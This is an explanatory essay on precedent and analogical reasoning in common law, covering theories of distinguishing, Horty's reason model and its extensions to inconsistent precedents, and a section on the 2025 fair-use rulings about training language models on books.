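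Alexander and Sherwin could reply that a list of weighted considerations is just a long principle. This is right in the sense that a judge who says the locked door was a reason to hold the company liable has to say the same about any case exactly like this one. But a "principle" that covers only exact duplicates would be useless for deciding the next case. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, notes a similar trick with the word "rule". Any inference goes from premises to a conclusion, so we can always write down the rule "from these premises, infer this conclusion", but that doesn't mean everyone who reasons believes in rules. Premise 3 is true if "principle" means any general reason, but then it doesn't show that judges need a rule they can state beforehand.

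Premise 4 also depends on what counts as a rule. Rigoni reports that Alexander and Sherwin use "rule-based" for theories whose rules are strict, meaning that they decide the outcome whenever they apply, and come entirely from individual past cases. Once a judge has a strict rule, the old case is redundant. Other writers allow rules with exceptions. If "people who rent out private rooms answer for thefts from them" is only a presumption, O'Brien still has to ask whether something about steamboats defeats it, and he may look at *Carpenter* to see what defeated the claim to strict liability there.

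The old case may also explain why the principle has any authority. A judge might think that nobody should have to pay for a theft without being negligent, and would abolish the innkeepers' rule if it were up to her. She still applies something like it to steamboats because courts have applied the rule to inns and she thinks the law should be coherent.

Alexander answers that a principle that fits a set of decisions will also fit the mistaken ones, so the principle must itself be mistaken, since a correct one would not support them. Nobody enacted the principle either, so he sees no reason for a judge to decide a new case by it. Lamond gives the usual response, which is that a flawed principle can have some force if it is close to the right one and explains the existing cases. He imagines a legal system in which people pay for the harm they cause only if they behaved unreasonably, even though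 morality sometimes requires reasonable people to pay as well. A judge who applies the legal principle there will usually be right or nearly right, and she will treat the new defendant as earlier courts treated the others. This seems reasonable when the flaw is small, but much less so when the decisions rest on a seriously wrong principle. Courts can refuse to extend such decisions, as Lamond's example of the marital rape rule shows.

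The remaining premise, premise 5, concerns intuition. An experienced judge's sense that two cases are close may be quite reliable, just as an experienced doctor may recognise an illness before she can say how. But we trust the doctor because her patients' outcomes show how often she is right. Judges have no comparable record, because people dispute what the right answers are. A judge who relies only on intuition also gives the losing party no reasoning to answer. So premise 5 is too strong as a description of how judges think, but about right as a standard for what they write in their opinions.

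### Useful or determinate?

Defenders of analogy have several replies, which address two different complaints. The first complaint is that comparing cases is pointless, since a judge could think about the principle directly. The second is that it is indeterminate, because the decided cases leave more than one answer open and the judge needs something else to choose between them.

Levi, Sunstein and Brewer can all reply that people often find a principle only by comparing cases. Parker would have had no reason to think about extinguished debts if he had considered moral obligation in the abstract. He found the condition by asking what the earlier cases had in common that *Mills* lacked. This answers the first complaint well, and it shows what is wrong with premise 4 as an account of how judges learn. It doesn't do much to answer the second complaint, because two judges who study the same cases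 can reach different principles, as the last two rows of the table show.

Sunstein's point that people can agree on a case without agreeing on its principle is also mainly about usefulness. A court with divided views can still decide today's dispute, and the losers have less to resent because the court hasn't rejected their whole outlook. The result is determinate enough as long as the judges agree, but their agreement may end with the next case. Suppose a thief robs a passenger on a small ferry with two cabins and a crew of three. The judge who wanted to improve the hiring of crews may see little to gain, the judge who wanted to spread losses may doubt that so few fares can cover them, and the judge who thought Adams had paid for safety will see no difference. The shared principle about private rooms covers the ferry, but each judge now has to decide whether to make an exception, and they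 will turn to the deeper reasons they had put aside.

Nine years before the book with Alexander, Sherwin (1999) defended the practice of analogy in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* on grounds unrelated to its logic. Sherwin argues that looking at past cases gives judges a wealth of data, draws on the work of many judges over time, corrects biases that might lead a judge to discount earlier decisions, and keeps legal change gradual. Judges will sometimes go wrong whether they reason by analogy or think openly about what would be best, so it makes sense to ask which habit produces better decisions overall. Sherwin doesn't claim that analogy gives unique answers, and the article is compatible with the later critique. A habit can improve decisions even if each separate argument is weak, just as reading old accident reports may make someone a better engineer although no report settles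 how to build the next bridge.

Brewer comes closest to answering the second complaint when he says that "underdetermination must not be conflated with a lack of rational constraint". In the table, the decided cases eliminated three guesses out of five. A judge who wanted to make every carrier an insurer of its passengers' wallets could not have done so without confronting *Carpenter*. A court therefore cannot do whatever it likes with its precedents. The milder complaint still holds, because the precedents often leave two or three principles standing and a judge has to choose between them on other grounds.

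### Schoolchildren and language models

Copyright lawyers have long argued by analogy about new machines. Patry (2006) reports in *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning* that Weinreb and Posner both discuss a series of such cases. In *Buck v. Jewell-La Salle Realty Co.* (1931), a hotel picked up radio broadcasts and piped the music to its guests' rooms. The Supreme Court held that the hotel had itself performed the music. In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists* (1968), a cable company picked up television broadcasts with a large antenna and sent them to its subscribers by wire. This seems much like what the hotel did, but the Court held that the company had not performed anything, comparing its antenna to one that viewers might put on their own roofs.

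Two rulings of June 2025 concern the training of language models. Both came from the federal district court for Northern California, where one judge's rulings do not bind the others. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude models, and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued the maker of the Llama models. Both companies had copied books without permission and used them for training. They relied on fair use, a defence that permits some unauthorised copying. Courts weigh four factors in applying it, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work.

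On 23 June, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, though he did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies. The authors had argued that the models would produce a flood of competing writing. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also lead to an explosion of competing works. He said copyright law aims to advance original works, not to protect authors against competition.

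Judge Vince Chhabria decided the Meta case two days later and rejected the comparison. In its market effects, he wrote, teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He worried about less famous writers in particular. He thought machine-written books probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding enough readers to keep writing.

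The judges disagreed about which kinds of market harm count against fair use, not about the facts of teaching or whether a language model differs from a child. Both accepted that the companies had copied the books for a purpose very different from the books' own, which counts towards fair use. Alsup's principle is that competition from new works doesn't count as harm if those works don't copy the old ones. Chhabria's is that copyright exists to keep people writing, so a flood of rival works does count if the defendant made it possible by copying.

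A fanciful example shows the difference between the two principles more clearly than the real facts do. In it, a school copies an author's novels without permission and uses them to train one pupil, who then writes ten thousand readable and entirely original novels a day. Under Alsup's principle, the author still has no complaint about the competition, but under Chhabria's she may well have one, even though the pupil is a human child. The number of books matters under Chhabria's principle and not under Alsup's, so arguing about how much a model resembles a pupil would not bring the two judges closer to agreement.

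This pair of rulings supports the critics of analogy on one point. Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren persuades only a reader who already accepts that the law ignores competition of this kind, a principle he states alongside it. But the comparison also gave Chhabria a concrete case on which everyone agrees, since nobody wants to ban English lessons, and he had to say what was different about the models. The principle alone might not have made him do that. He answered that one person can now produce countless works very cheaply, which shows later litigants what evidence to bring.

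In *Kadrey*, Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would dilute the market for their books. He said that in many other circumstances training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal. He and Alsup both held that the training before them was lawful, which resembles one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, but their agreement wouldn't extend to every case. An author with good evidence of lost sales to machine-written novels could expect to win on market dilution before Chhabria and lose on it before Alsup.

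## How a court distinguishes a precedent

Judges Alsup and Chhabria did not have to follow each other's rulings, so Chhabria could reject the comparison with schoolchildren and say why. But a judge who doesn't want to follow a binding precedent and can't overrule it has to distinguish it.

### The painting and the loan

Lamond's trust example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a court distinguishes a precedent. Suppose the property in both of his cases is a painting. The first recipient had to return hers, while the second used hers as security for a loan before anyone discovered the wrong. The two cases are otherwise the same.

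| Fact | Favours | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| She received trust property | beneficiary | yes | yes |
| The trustee gave it away in breach of trust | beneficiary | yes | yes |
| She paid nothing for it | beneficiary | yes | yes |
| The trustee had good title to it | recipient | yes | yes |
| The trustee had the legal power to transfer it | recipient | yes | yes |
| She acted in good faith | recipient | yes | yes |
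| She relied on the gift to her cost | recipient | no | yes |

Neither the beneficiary nor the recipient knew what the trustee was doing, so the first court could not choose between them on the basis of innocence. The need for secure transfers of property favoured the recipient, since the trustee had the power to transfer the painting, but the principle that nobody can pass on more than they own favoured the beneficiary. The court decided for the beneficiary, and its ratio consists of the first three facts in the table.

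When the first recipient gave her painting back, she was no worse off than if the trustee had never given it to her, but the second has taken on a loan that she might not otherwise have taken and stands to lose her security for it. The court may therefore rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her detriment can keep the property even where the three old facts are present. The second beneficiary would then lose the painting but could still sue the trustee for its value.

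The new ruling has to meet two formal conditions, which legal theorists associate with the philosopher Joseph Raz and his book *The Authority of Law* (1979):

1. It must keep all the facts in the old ratio and add at least one more.
2. It must still support the result of the earlier case.

The ruling about reliance meets both requirements. It keeps the three original facts and adds a fourth. The beneficiary in the first case would still have won under it, because the recipient in that case had not relied on her gift.

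Suppose the court had instead let the second recipient keep the painting because she acted in good faith. This ruling also adds a fact, so it meets the first condition. But the first recipient acted in good faith too, and under this ruling she would have kept her painting. The ruling therefore fails the second condition, and only a court with the power to overrule the first decision could adopt it.

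### Can a rule bind a court that may narrow it?

In *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, Lamond (2005) describes as conventional the view that a precedent lays down a rule in its ratio, and that this rule binds later courts in every case within its scope. The rule is meant to settle the law so that people and courts know what to do. On this view, a precedent works much like a statute, except that readers have to extract the rule from the judgment.

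Distinguishing is awkward for this view, because the second court didn't apply the rule to a case that met all its conditions. The usual explanation is that all courts, even those that can't overrule the precedent, have a limited power to narrow its rule. That would let the English Court of Appeal rewrite the House of Lords' rules whenever a case had some new feature, as long as the new rule gave the same result in the original case.

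It is unclear why anyone would design a system of rules this way. A rule treats a class of cases alike despite their differences so that people can predict how it will apply to them. Drivers could predict very little from a speed limit if any constable could exempt a new class of drivers, as long as the first driver ever fined under it still counted as speeding.

The explanation also doesn't match how lawyers talk. When a court overrules a precedent, lawyers say that the law has changed, and the change normally applies to past events too. But they don't usually think the law has changed when a court distinguishes a precedent. They regard the old ruling as having always been open to distinctions that the first court didn't mention, and a competent lawyer is expected to anticipate some of them.

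Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, makes the same criticism in his lecture *Precedent in English Law* (2024). He accepts that a power to narrow rules reconciles distinguishing with the rule view "purely as a matter of logic". But he can't see why lower courts should have the power to narrow higher courts' rules, and he doubts that lawyers think they are using it.

### Repairs to the rule view

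Raz and Schauer have each suggested a further limit that would make distinguishing more like ordinary reasoning with rules. Lamond reports that Raz would let the later court make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. In the second trust case, the judge would ask whether the first court would have let a recipient keep a painting that she had used as security. Judges interpret statutes in a similar way when they ask what the legislature intended. Raz's limit also answers the worry about lower courts, because they would be completing the higher court's rule rather than changing it.

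Schauer suggests a presumption against distinguishing. The judge would presume that the second recipient must return the painting, and would rule otherwise only for a strong enough reason. Judges do something similar when they make an exception to a statute.

Lamond objects that courts observe neither limit. They sometimes reread an earlier judgment to see what the court would have said, but they also introduce distinctions without considering this, and no legal rule requires them to. They also aren't particularly reluctant to distinguish cases. *Reasoning by Precedent* (Stevens, 2018) reports a related argument from Lamond's article. If distinguishing meant changing a rule, we would expect judges to need more justification for distinguishing a precedent than for following it, but they seem to do either with equal ease.

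This objection is about what courts do, and Lamond supports it with a lawyer's general knowledge of the practice rather than a count of cases. A defender of rules could accept it and say that courts ought to behave differently. Stevens says that Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin go further: they admit that their account of precedent as strict rules has no place for distinguishing, and they would abolish the practice. The second recipient would then have to return her painting unless a court with the power to overrule the first decision did so. The outcome of such disputes would be easier to predict, but courts would apply a ruling to facts that nobody had in mind when making it.

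Another way to save the rule view is to make the rule narrower. The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart took the binding part of a precedent to be the "material facts" necessary for its result, rather than the court's stated ruling. Lamond replies that without the court's own reasoning we can't tell which description of a fact is material. The first recipient paid nothing, but she also paid less than an adequate price, less than a reasonable price, less than the beneficiary would have accepted and less than the trustee could have got on the open market. If the next recipient pays a token £10 for a valuable painting, the result may depend on which of these descriptions the rule contains. The proposal also doesn't eliminate distinguishing, since the second recipient also paid nothing and a court might still let her keep the painting.

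Stephen Perry and Michael Moore say that the justification behind a ruling binds later courts, rather than the ruling itself. This makes some distinctions easy to explain. If the first court ordered the painting back because someone who got it free loses nothing by returning it, that justification doesn't cover a recipient who has since relied on the gift. But the first court might instead have reasoned that a trustee can't pass on more than he owns. That justification covers both cases equally, yet a court could still distinguish the precedent because it thinks the recipient's reliance matters more.

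### Lamond's alternative: a judgment on the balance of reasons

Lamond thinks all these accounts try to explain how a court can depart from something that binds it in advance. In *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, he argues that a precedent is a decision about which side had the better reasons on one set of facts. On his account, later courts must treat that decision as correct when they decide their own cases, but it doesn't settle those cases in advance.

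The ratio still matters on this account, but it shows only which facts were sufficient given everything else in the case. The first court held that the recipient's good faith and the trustee's power to transfer the painting did not outweigh the three facts in the ratio. It did not consider what would outweigh them in other circumstances. When a later case falls within the ratio, the judge has to consider the precedent. She then asks whether other things are equal, and if they are, she should decide the same way.

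Lamond concludes that a later court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it. The judge in the second case accepts the first court's assessment of the old facts but assesses the new ones herself. She does not have to guess what the first court would have said about loans.

This explains why good faith can't distinguish the second case. The first court weighed good faith and decided it was not enough, so a later judge who says it is enough implies that the first court got the balance wrong. Robert Mullins makes the same point about a formal version of the theory in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (2026). In that version, a court that distinguishes a precedent must rely on at least one opposing fact that the precedent lacked.

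To apply the test to *Adams*, suppose that *Carpenter* had bound Judge O'Brien and had covered every carrier of sleeping passengers. He could not then have distinguished it on the ground that a sleeping passenger can't guard his money or needs to trust the crew, because Carpenter had also been asleep and had needed to trust the porter. He could have distinguished it on the ground that the passenger in *Adams* had a locked stateroom, because Carpenter had only a curtain.

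Lamond's account also explains some habits of common-law judges. They describe the facts at length, although only a few of them end up in the ratio, because the decision was a judgment on all of them together. They take little care over the exact wording of the ratio, and later courts don't treat that wording as binding, whereas a legislature is expected to word a statute carefully. Leggatt gives the example of *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which a landowner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Lawyers talk about "the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*" as if it were a clause in a statute, but they still argue about which activities it covers and whether the victim has to be a neighbouring landowner.

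### A judge who thinks the precedent was wrong

The account is easiest to apply when the judge agrees with the precedent, but precedent matters mainly when she disagrees. Suppose a judge thinks the first recipient should have kept her painting, and the next case is the same except that the property is a cottage. She would like to say that the precedent concerned a painting and doesn't apply to land, because she thinks the reasons never supported the first decision and she doesn't want to extend the mistake. If she may distinguish the cases for that reason, precedents hardly bind anyone.

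According to Lamond, the judge must treat the earlier decision as correct and ask whether the new fact gives the recipient a better case than the first recipient had. The property being a cottage doesn't improve the recipient's case unless there is some reason to treat land differently here. The same is true of the trust being implied by law rather than expressly created. If the difference adds nothing to the recipient's case, the judge must follow the precedent, however much she dislikes it.

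In a 1989 article, Alexander denied that judges can generally make comparisons of this kind. Suppose the judge would give the beneficiary's reasons a weight of 5 and the first recipient's a weight of 7. She learns from the precedent that the beneficiary's reasons in fact weighed more, but not how much more. The second recipient's loan adds 2 to the recipient's side, bringing it to 9. The second recipient wins if the beneficiary's reasons weigh 8 but loses if they weigh 10. The judge can't use her own view to choose between 8 and 10, because she would have given those reasons a weight of 5.

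Lamond can reply that she only has to compare the recipients with each other and doesn't need to know the beneficiary's number. The second recipient has 9 where the first had 7, so the second recipient's case is stronger and the court may distinguish the precedent. The recipient of the cottage has 7, the same as the first recipient, so the court may not distinguish it. A judge can often see that one case is stronger than another without being able to say how strong either is.

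This seems to me the right way to rule out irrelevant differences, but it does much less to rule out relevant differences that are very small. Suppose a recipient spent £20 on having the painting cleaned. She has relied on the gift to her detriment, so her case is a little stronger than the first recipient's, and we might give it 7.1. If any improvement is enough to distinguish the case, a hostile judge can use the £20 as an excuse to let the recipient keep a very valuable painting. If the improvement has to be big enough to change the result, the judge needs to know how far ahead the beneficiary was, and Alexander's objection applies again. A judge who sincerely accepted the first decision would presumably say that £20 is nowhere near enough. But a judge who thinks the decision was wrong has to imagine what she would say if she thought it was right.

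### Whether Lamond and Raz really disagree

McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that the core of Lamond's account permits and forbids exactly the same decisions as Raz's. McBride also says that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account, needs several contestable assumptions to reach a result Raz reaches without them, and is mistaken about how legal doctrine develops, the one part of his theory that goes beyond Raz's.

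The trust cases make the claim of equivalence plausible. Under Raz's conditions, a court cannot distinguish on the basis of good faith, because the narrower ruling would no longer support the first result. Lamond's account also rules this out, because the first court had already weighed good faith. Both allow the court to distinguish on the basis of the loan. Under either account, a court cannot distinguish using facts that were present in the precedent and did not change its result.

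The cottage is a harder case because a ruling that covers paintings but not cottages meets both of Raz's formal conditions, since the first beneficiary would still get her painting back. Lamond, however, requires some reason to treat land differently. The two accounts therefore coincide only if Raz's also requires a court to have a good reason for narrowing a ruling. This is a modest assumption, since even a legislature should have a reason when it amends a statute.

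If McBride is right, we can't decide between the accounts by looking at which precedents courts distinguish. Stevens also groups Lamond's theory with the rule theories, because the facts that justified the old decision still work as the conditions of a rule, though one that gives way easily. Lamond thinks the choice matters anyway because it affects what precedent is for. Precedents settle the law if they are rules, but if they are decisions on the balance of reasons, they give judges who disagree some fixed starting points without making those judges legislators. The difference probably matters little to the second recipient, who wants to know whether she can keep her painting.

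### Three things people mean by "a distinction can always be found"

Sceptics about precedent often say that a judge can always find a distinction. This can mean any of three things:

- There is always some difference between two cases.
- A judge can always write the difference into a narrower ruling.
- The difference always justifies a different result.

Any two cases differ in some way. Even two identical gifts of identical paintings happen at different times or in different places. A difference alone does not free a judge from precedent. Stevens imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for cleaning hers. The parent says that she isn't being inconsistent, because one of the children has a missing tooth. That difference is real, but it doesn't justify treating the children differently.

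A judge can write almost any difference into a narrower ruling, because the two formal conditions are so weak. Suppose a third recipient knew that the trustee was stealing. A ruling that recipients must return trust property *unless they knew about the theft* meets both conditions, since it keeps the old facts, adds a new one and leaves the first result as it was. Yet the ruling is absurd, because her knowledge weakens her claim to keep the property. Alexander and Sherwin argue in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* that the conditions don't constrain judges, because a judge whose ruling fails them can always find an equivalent that passes. For example, if the court can't let the second recipient keep her painting on the ground of good faith alone, it could let her keep it on the ground that she acted in good faith and received it on a Thursday, provided the first recipient got hers on a Monday.

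Lord Denning came close to this in 1959, when he was sitting in the House of Lords and disagreed with one of its 1931 decisions. The Lords could not yet overrule their own decisions. Denning called the earlier case "a decision on the particular facts of the paint shop and nothing else", and said it might bind them in another case about such a paint shop. Leggatt treats this as an extreme example of what a strict doctrine of precedent encourages. Judges who can't overrule a decision may accept smaller differences as reasons not to follow it.

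Other precedents can block a particular distinction. If a higher court has ordered a recipient who relied on her gift to return it, a judge can no longer narrow the rule to recipients who haven't relied, because the narrower rule must also support that result. The judge could still look for another distinction, such as a larger loan. Each new decision rules out some distinctions, but some always remain.

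Not every difference between two cases justifies a different result. Nobody thinks that the missing tooth justifies the punishment, or that the day of the week decides who owns a painting. Leggatt's definition of distinguishing therefore requires a significant difference that justifies another result. The disagreement is about which differences do that and who decides. Raz's limit, as Lamond describes it, leaves the question to the imagined judgment of the earlier court, while Lamond leaves it to the later judge.

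In the second trust case, then, the beneficiary should ask what happened to the borrowed money. It would not help her to deny that the loan was a difference, or to complain that the court couldn't put it into a ruling. If the recipient still has the money, she can pay off the loan and return the painting, and is hardly worse off than the first recipient was. If she put it into a business that failed, and would never have borrowed it without the painting, her argument is much harder for the beneficiary to answer.

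## A formal account of when a precedent binds

On Lamond's account, a court that distinguishes a precedent must rely on something the first court did not weigh. The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal theory, the reason model. Anyone with a list of the relevant types of fact can use it to work out which later cases a precedent settles and which it leaves open. Mullins explains the model with a dispute about animals on aeroplanes.

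### The crocodile and the assistance dog

The model describes a dispute by its factors, which are types of fact that each favour one side, as the recipient's good faith did in the trust cases. A decided case has three parts: its facts (all the factors present), the court's reason (the winner's factors that the court treated as sufficient) and the outcome. The reason corresponds to the ratio.

In the first case, an airline refused to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board, and he sued for discrimination. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favours the passenger. It was also a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. The airline won because of the risk.

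This decision ranks the risk above the restraint. In general, a decision ranks the court's reason above every set of the loser's factors in that case. Any larger set of the winner's factors containing that reason also ranks above them, since further facts in the winner's favour can't weaken the winner's case. Formally, if one side wins a case with facts X for the reason R, then U ranks below V whenever U is a set of the loser's factors found in X and V is a set of the winner's factors that includes all of R.

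A case base contains all the rankings that its cases establish. It is inconsistent if it ranks some U below V and also V below U. Given a consistent case base, a court may decide for one side on a particular reason if adding that decision would keep the case base consistent. The court must decide for one side if there is no reason on which it may decide for the other.

A second passenger wants to bring a dog. The dog is restrained but still a risk, and it is her assistance animal. The new court can't find for her on the ground that the dog is restrained, because the court in the crocodile case ranked risk above restraint. But it may find for her because the dog is an assistance animal, since the earlier court never compared that fact with the risk. It may also follow the crocodile case and find for the airline.

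Suppose she wins because it is an assistance dog. The case base now ranks assistance above risk and risk above restraint, which is consistent. The crocodile decision keeps its full force, and later courts must also respect the new ranking.

Raz's two conditions give the same answers here. A court could narrow the crocodile ruling to "risky animals that are not assistance animals", because the airline would still have won the first case. It couldn't narrow the ruling to "risky animals that nobody has restrained", because the crocodile's owner would then have won. Horty has proved that the two approaches are equivalent in this formal setting. His proof lends some support to McBride's claim that Lamond's theory and Raz's permit the same decisions.

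### The result model

Under the result model, a precedent binds only where the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one was. The new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the old case, and no factor for the loser that the old case lacked. The reason the court gave for its decision does not affect whether the precedent binds.

Both models let the court find for the owner of the assistance dog. They disagree about a third passenger, whose assistance dog is a risk and is not restrained by a leash or cage. In the reason model, she must win because the second court said that assistance was enough to outweigh the risk. In the result model, the airline may win because the earlier dog was restrained, so her case is weaker than the earlier one.

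Mullins, following Horty, connects the result model with Goodhart's view that only the material facts and the outcome of a precedent bind. This view is cautious about a court's authority, since the second court never had an unrestrained dog in front of it. But it means that the judge's explanation can only help later courts find out which facts mattered, and does not itself bind them. According to Horty, most legal theorists think that a court's stated reasons do affect what its decision requires.

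### Counting what one precedent settles

A small example shows how much the models differ. Suppose the law recognises six factors, of which p1, p2 and p3 favour the plaintiff and d1, d2 and d3 favour the defendant. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible fact situations. In the only precedent, the plaintiff won on the facts {p1, p2, d1} for the reason {p1}.

Half of the situations (32) contain p1 and so fall within the ratio. In the reason model, the plaintiff must win such a case only if the defendant has no factor beyond d1. If d2 or d3 is present, the court may cite it and find for the defendant. In the result model, the court is bound only if p2 is also present, because the plaintiff in the precedent had it.

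| Defendant's factors | p1 only | p1, p2 | p1, p3 | p1, p2, p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | reason model | both models | reason model | both models |
| d1 | reason model | both models (the precedent itself) | reason model | both models |
| any of the six sets containing d2 or d3 | neither | neither | neither | neither |

*Which model requires a decision for the plaintiff, in the 32 situations that contain p1*

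The reason model therefore forces the outcome in 8 of the 32 situations, and the result model in 4. These figures overstate the precedent's effect. In the top row the defendant has no factor on his side, so he would presumably lose without any precedent, and one of the other situations repeats the precedent itself. That leaves three new disputes in which the precedent makes a difference under the reason model, and only one under the result model.

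The share of situations in which the precedent forces the outcome also shrinks as the law recognises more defence factors. Adding a fourth, d4, raises the number of situations containing p1 to 64, but the reason model still forces the outcome in only 8 of them, so the share falls from a quarter to an eighth. In general, if k defence factors were absent from the precedent, the share is 1/2ᵏ. With twelve such factors, it is one in 4,096. Adding a plaintiff factor doesn't change the share, because it doubles both the number of forced situations and the total.

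These are counts of possible situations. Real disputes are not spread evenly over them, and a precedent may well cover the most common ones. Still, the arithmetic shows that precedents constrain courts in this model only if the list of factors is fairly short.

The model does not explain where the list of factors comes from, so it relies on lawyers to keep out factors such as the day of the week. It also sets no minimum size for a factor, so it gives no basis for rejecting the argument of the recipient who spent £20 on cleaning her painting. Mullins mentions extensions that deal with facts that come in degrees. The basic version also assumes that a factor favours the same side in every case, which some moral philosophers deny.

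Precedents that don't bind a court separately can't bind it together in this model either. Suppose one plaintiff won {p1, d1} and another won {p1, d2}, both for the reason {p1}. In {p1, d1, d2} the defendant may still win on d1 and d2 together, because neither court faced both. This is sensible, since two weak defences may add up to a good one, but it means a plaintiff can't secure her position by collecting precedents that each cover part of it.

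### Two precedents that point different ways

So far there has been only one relevant precedent at a time. To see what happens with two, imagine disputes about borrowed lawnmowers that come back broken. The owner is the plaintiff. The owner's case is stronger if the borrower left the mower out in the rain (p1) or returned it late (p2). The borrower's case is stronger if the mower was already old (d1) or the owner knew about a fault in the engine and kept quiet (d2).

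| Decided case | Winner | Reason | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borrower left an old mower in the rain {p1, d1} | owner | rain {p1} | rain above age |
| The borrower returned late a mower with a hidden fault {p2, d2} | borrower | hidden fault {d2} | hidden fault above lateness |

The next dispute has all four factors. A borrower left an old mower with a hidden fault out in the rain and returned it late. The facts in both ratios are present, and the two precedents favour different sides. But the precedents don't contradict each other, because the first court compared the rain with the mower's age, the second compared the hidden fault with lateness, and no court has yet compared the rain with the hidden fault.

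The court may therefore decide for either side, but its grounds are limited. It can find for the owner only if it relies on the rain, with or without the lateness, because the hidden fault is present again and the second court ranked it above lateness. It can find for the borrower only if it relies on the hidden fault, with or without the mower's age, because the first court ranked the rain above age.

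This restriction is mild, since each side can avoid it by relying on its better argument. But the lawyers can use it to identify which question is still open.

The court's decision then joins the case base. If the owner wins because of the rain, the decision ranks the rain above the age and the hidden fault together, and so above the hidden fault alone. Suppose a later borrower leaves a mower out in the rain but returns it on time, and the mower is fairly new but has a hidden fault. Before the decision, this case {p1, d2} could have gone either way, but now the owner must win. If the borrower had won the four-factor case because of the hidden fault, the borrower would have to win this one too.

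The court can also leave the later dispute open. If it finds for the owner because of the rain and the lateness together, it hasn't said that the rain alone outweighs a hidden fault. A reason with more factors covers fewer later cases, so a judge can limit a decision's effect by citing more of the facts. Whichever reason the court gives, both old precedents still bind on their own facts. A borrower who returns a mower late will still win if the only other factor is a hidden fault.

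### When the precedents already contradict each other

The mower precedents were consistent, but real collections of cases often aren't. If the case base already contains a contradiction, adding another case can't remove it, so no decision would leave the case base consistent. Under the reason model as defined so far, the court would then not be allowed to decide anything.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that courts don't have to keep the case base consistent, but must not add new inconsistency to it. If the case base is already consistent, this rule permits exactly the same decisions as the original rule.

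Canavotto's main example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change the country in which they pay income tax. Mr A had spent only one month in the new country, though he had a permanent job there. His home country won because the stay was short. Mrs B had also spent one month abroad and had a permanent job there, but she had opened a bank account too. She won because of the job. So the first court ranked the short stay above the job, and the second did the reverse. The second court could have avoided the contradiction by citing the job and the bank account together, since Mr A had no account.

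Mr C has spent one month abroad and has a permanent job there, but he still owns a house in his home country. Although the precedents contradict each other, the court must find for the home country, because a ruling for Mr C would add a new contradiction and a ruling for the home country would not. A ruling for Mr C would rank the job above the short stay and the house combined. Mr A's case implies the opposite, because it ranks the short stay alone above the job. This contradiction would be new because Mrs B didn't own a house at home. Informally, Mr C's case is weaker than Mrs B's, and the home country has a stronger case against him than it had against Mr A.

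If Mr C had sold his house, he would be in exactly Mr A's position, and the court could decide either way, because Mrs B's case would support him as much as Mr A's case would count against him. Later decisions under the rule would not remove this conflict, since they add rankings without removing any. Until a court overrules one of the two precedents, later courts can choose between them whenever a dispute involves only a short stay and a job.

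Canavotto also proves that a court always has at least one decision open to it, even when the precedents conflict. Suppose the court may not find for the defendant even on all his factors together. Then some earlier plaintiff must have won against all of those factors, for a reason that the present plaintiff also has. A ruling for the present plaintiff on all her factors would add no ranking that the earlier case doesn't already contain. So this ruling can't create a new contradiction, and the court may make it.

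Checking every pair of reasons for new contradictions would be impractical. With ten factors on each side, there are 2²⁰ pairs, or just over a million. Canavotto shows that it is enough to look for two kinds of decided case. A "defeater" of a proposed ruling is a case the other side won, where the reason now proposed was present but was outweighed by a reason that is also present now. A "supporter" is a case the same side won for a reason contained in the one now proposed, where every opposing factor in the new case was also present. The court may not make a ruling that has a defeater and no supporter. With fifty precedents for each side, this takes at most 150 comparisons. For a ruling in favour of Mr C, Mr A's case is a defeater, and Mrs B's case would be a supporter if it weren't for the house.

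A litigant may want to know why he lost as well as whether the court had a choice. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, build an explanation by adding the facts in stages. The short stay comes first and favours the home country. When the job is added, an opponent can cite Mrs B's case in reply. When the house is added, only Mr A's case still gives an answer, so the home country wins and the opponent has no more facts to add. If the argument starts with the job instead, the opponent replies with the short stay and Mr A's case, and Mr C has no reply. From the first sequence, Mr C can see that the house was decisive. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that whenever the court must find for one side, such an explanation exists for that side and not for the other.

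Sometimes both sides have supporters and defeaters, so the court may choose either. Canavotto suggests breaking the tie by counting them. In one example, each possible ruling for the plaintiff has one defeater and at least one supporter, while the only ruling for the defendant has two defeaters and one supporter, so the plaintiff has the better claim. Counting is reasonable if the precedents have equal standing, but it gives two trial-court decisions more weight than one from a supreme court. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the dates of decisions to a related model. It also removes the binding force of overruled cases and of cases decided *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of an authority that should have controlled them.

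### Reading extra facts into an old ruling

This account assumes that later courts accept the reason an earlier court gave, but they don't always. For example, the court might want the airline to win in the case of the unrestrained assistance dog. The airline has no new factor to offer, since the risk was present in the earlier assistance-dog case too. The only relevant difference is that this passenger lacks a factor that the earlier passenger had, because her dog is not on a leash. The court can't distinguish the precedent in the ordinary way, but it might say that the earlier passenger really won because her dog was an assistance animal *and* was restrained. On this reading, the precedent doesn't cover a loose dog.

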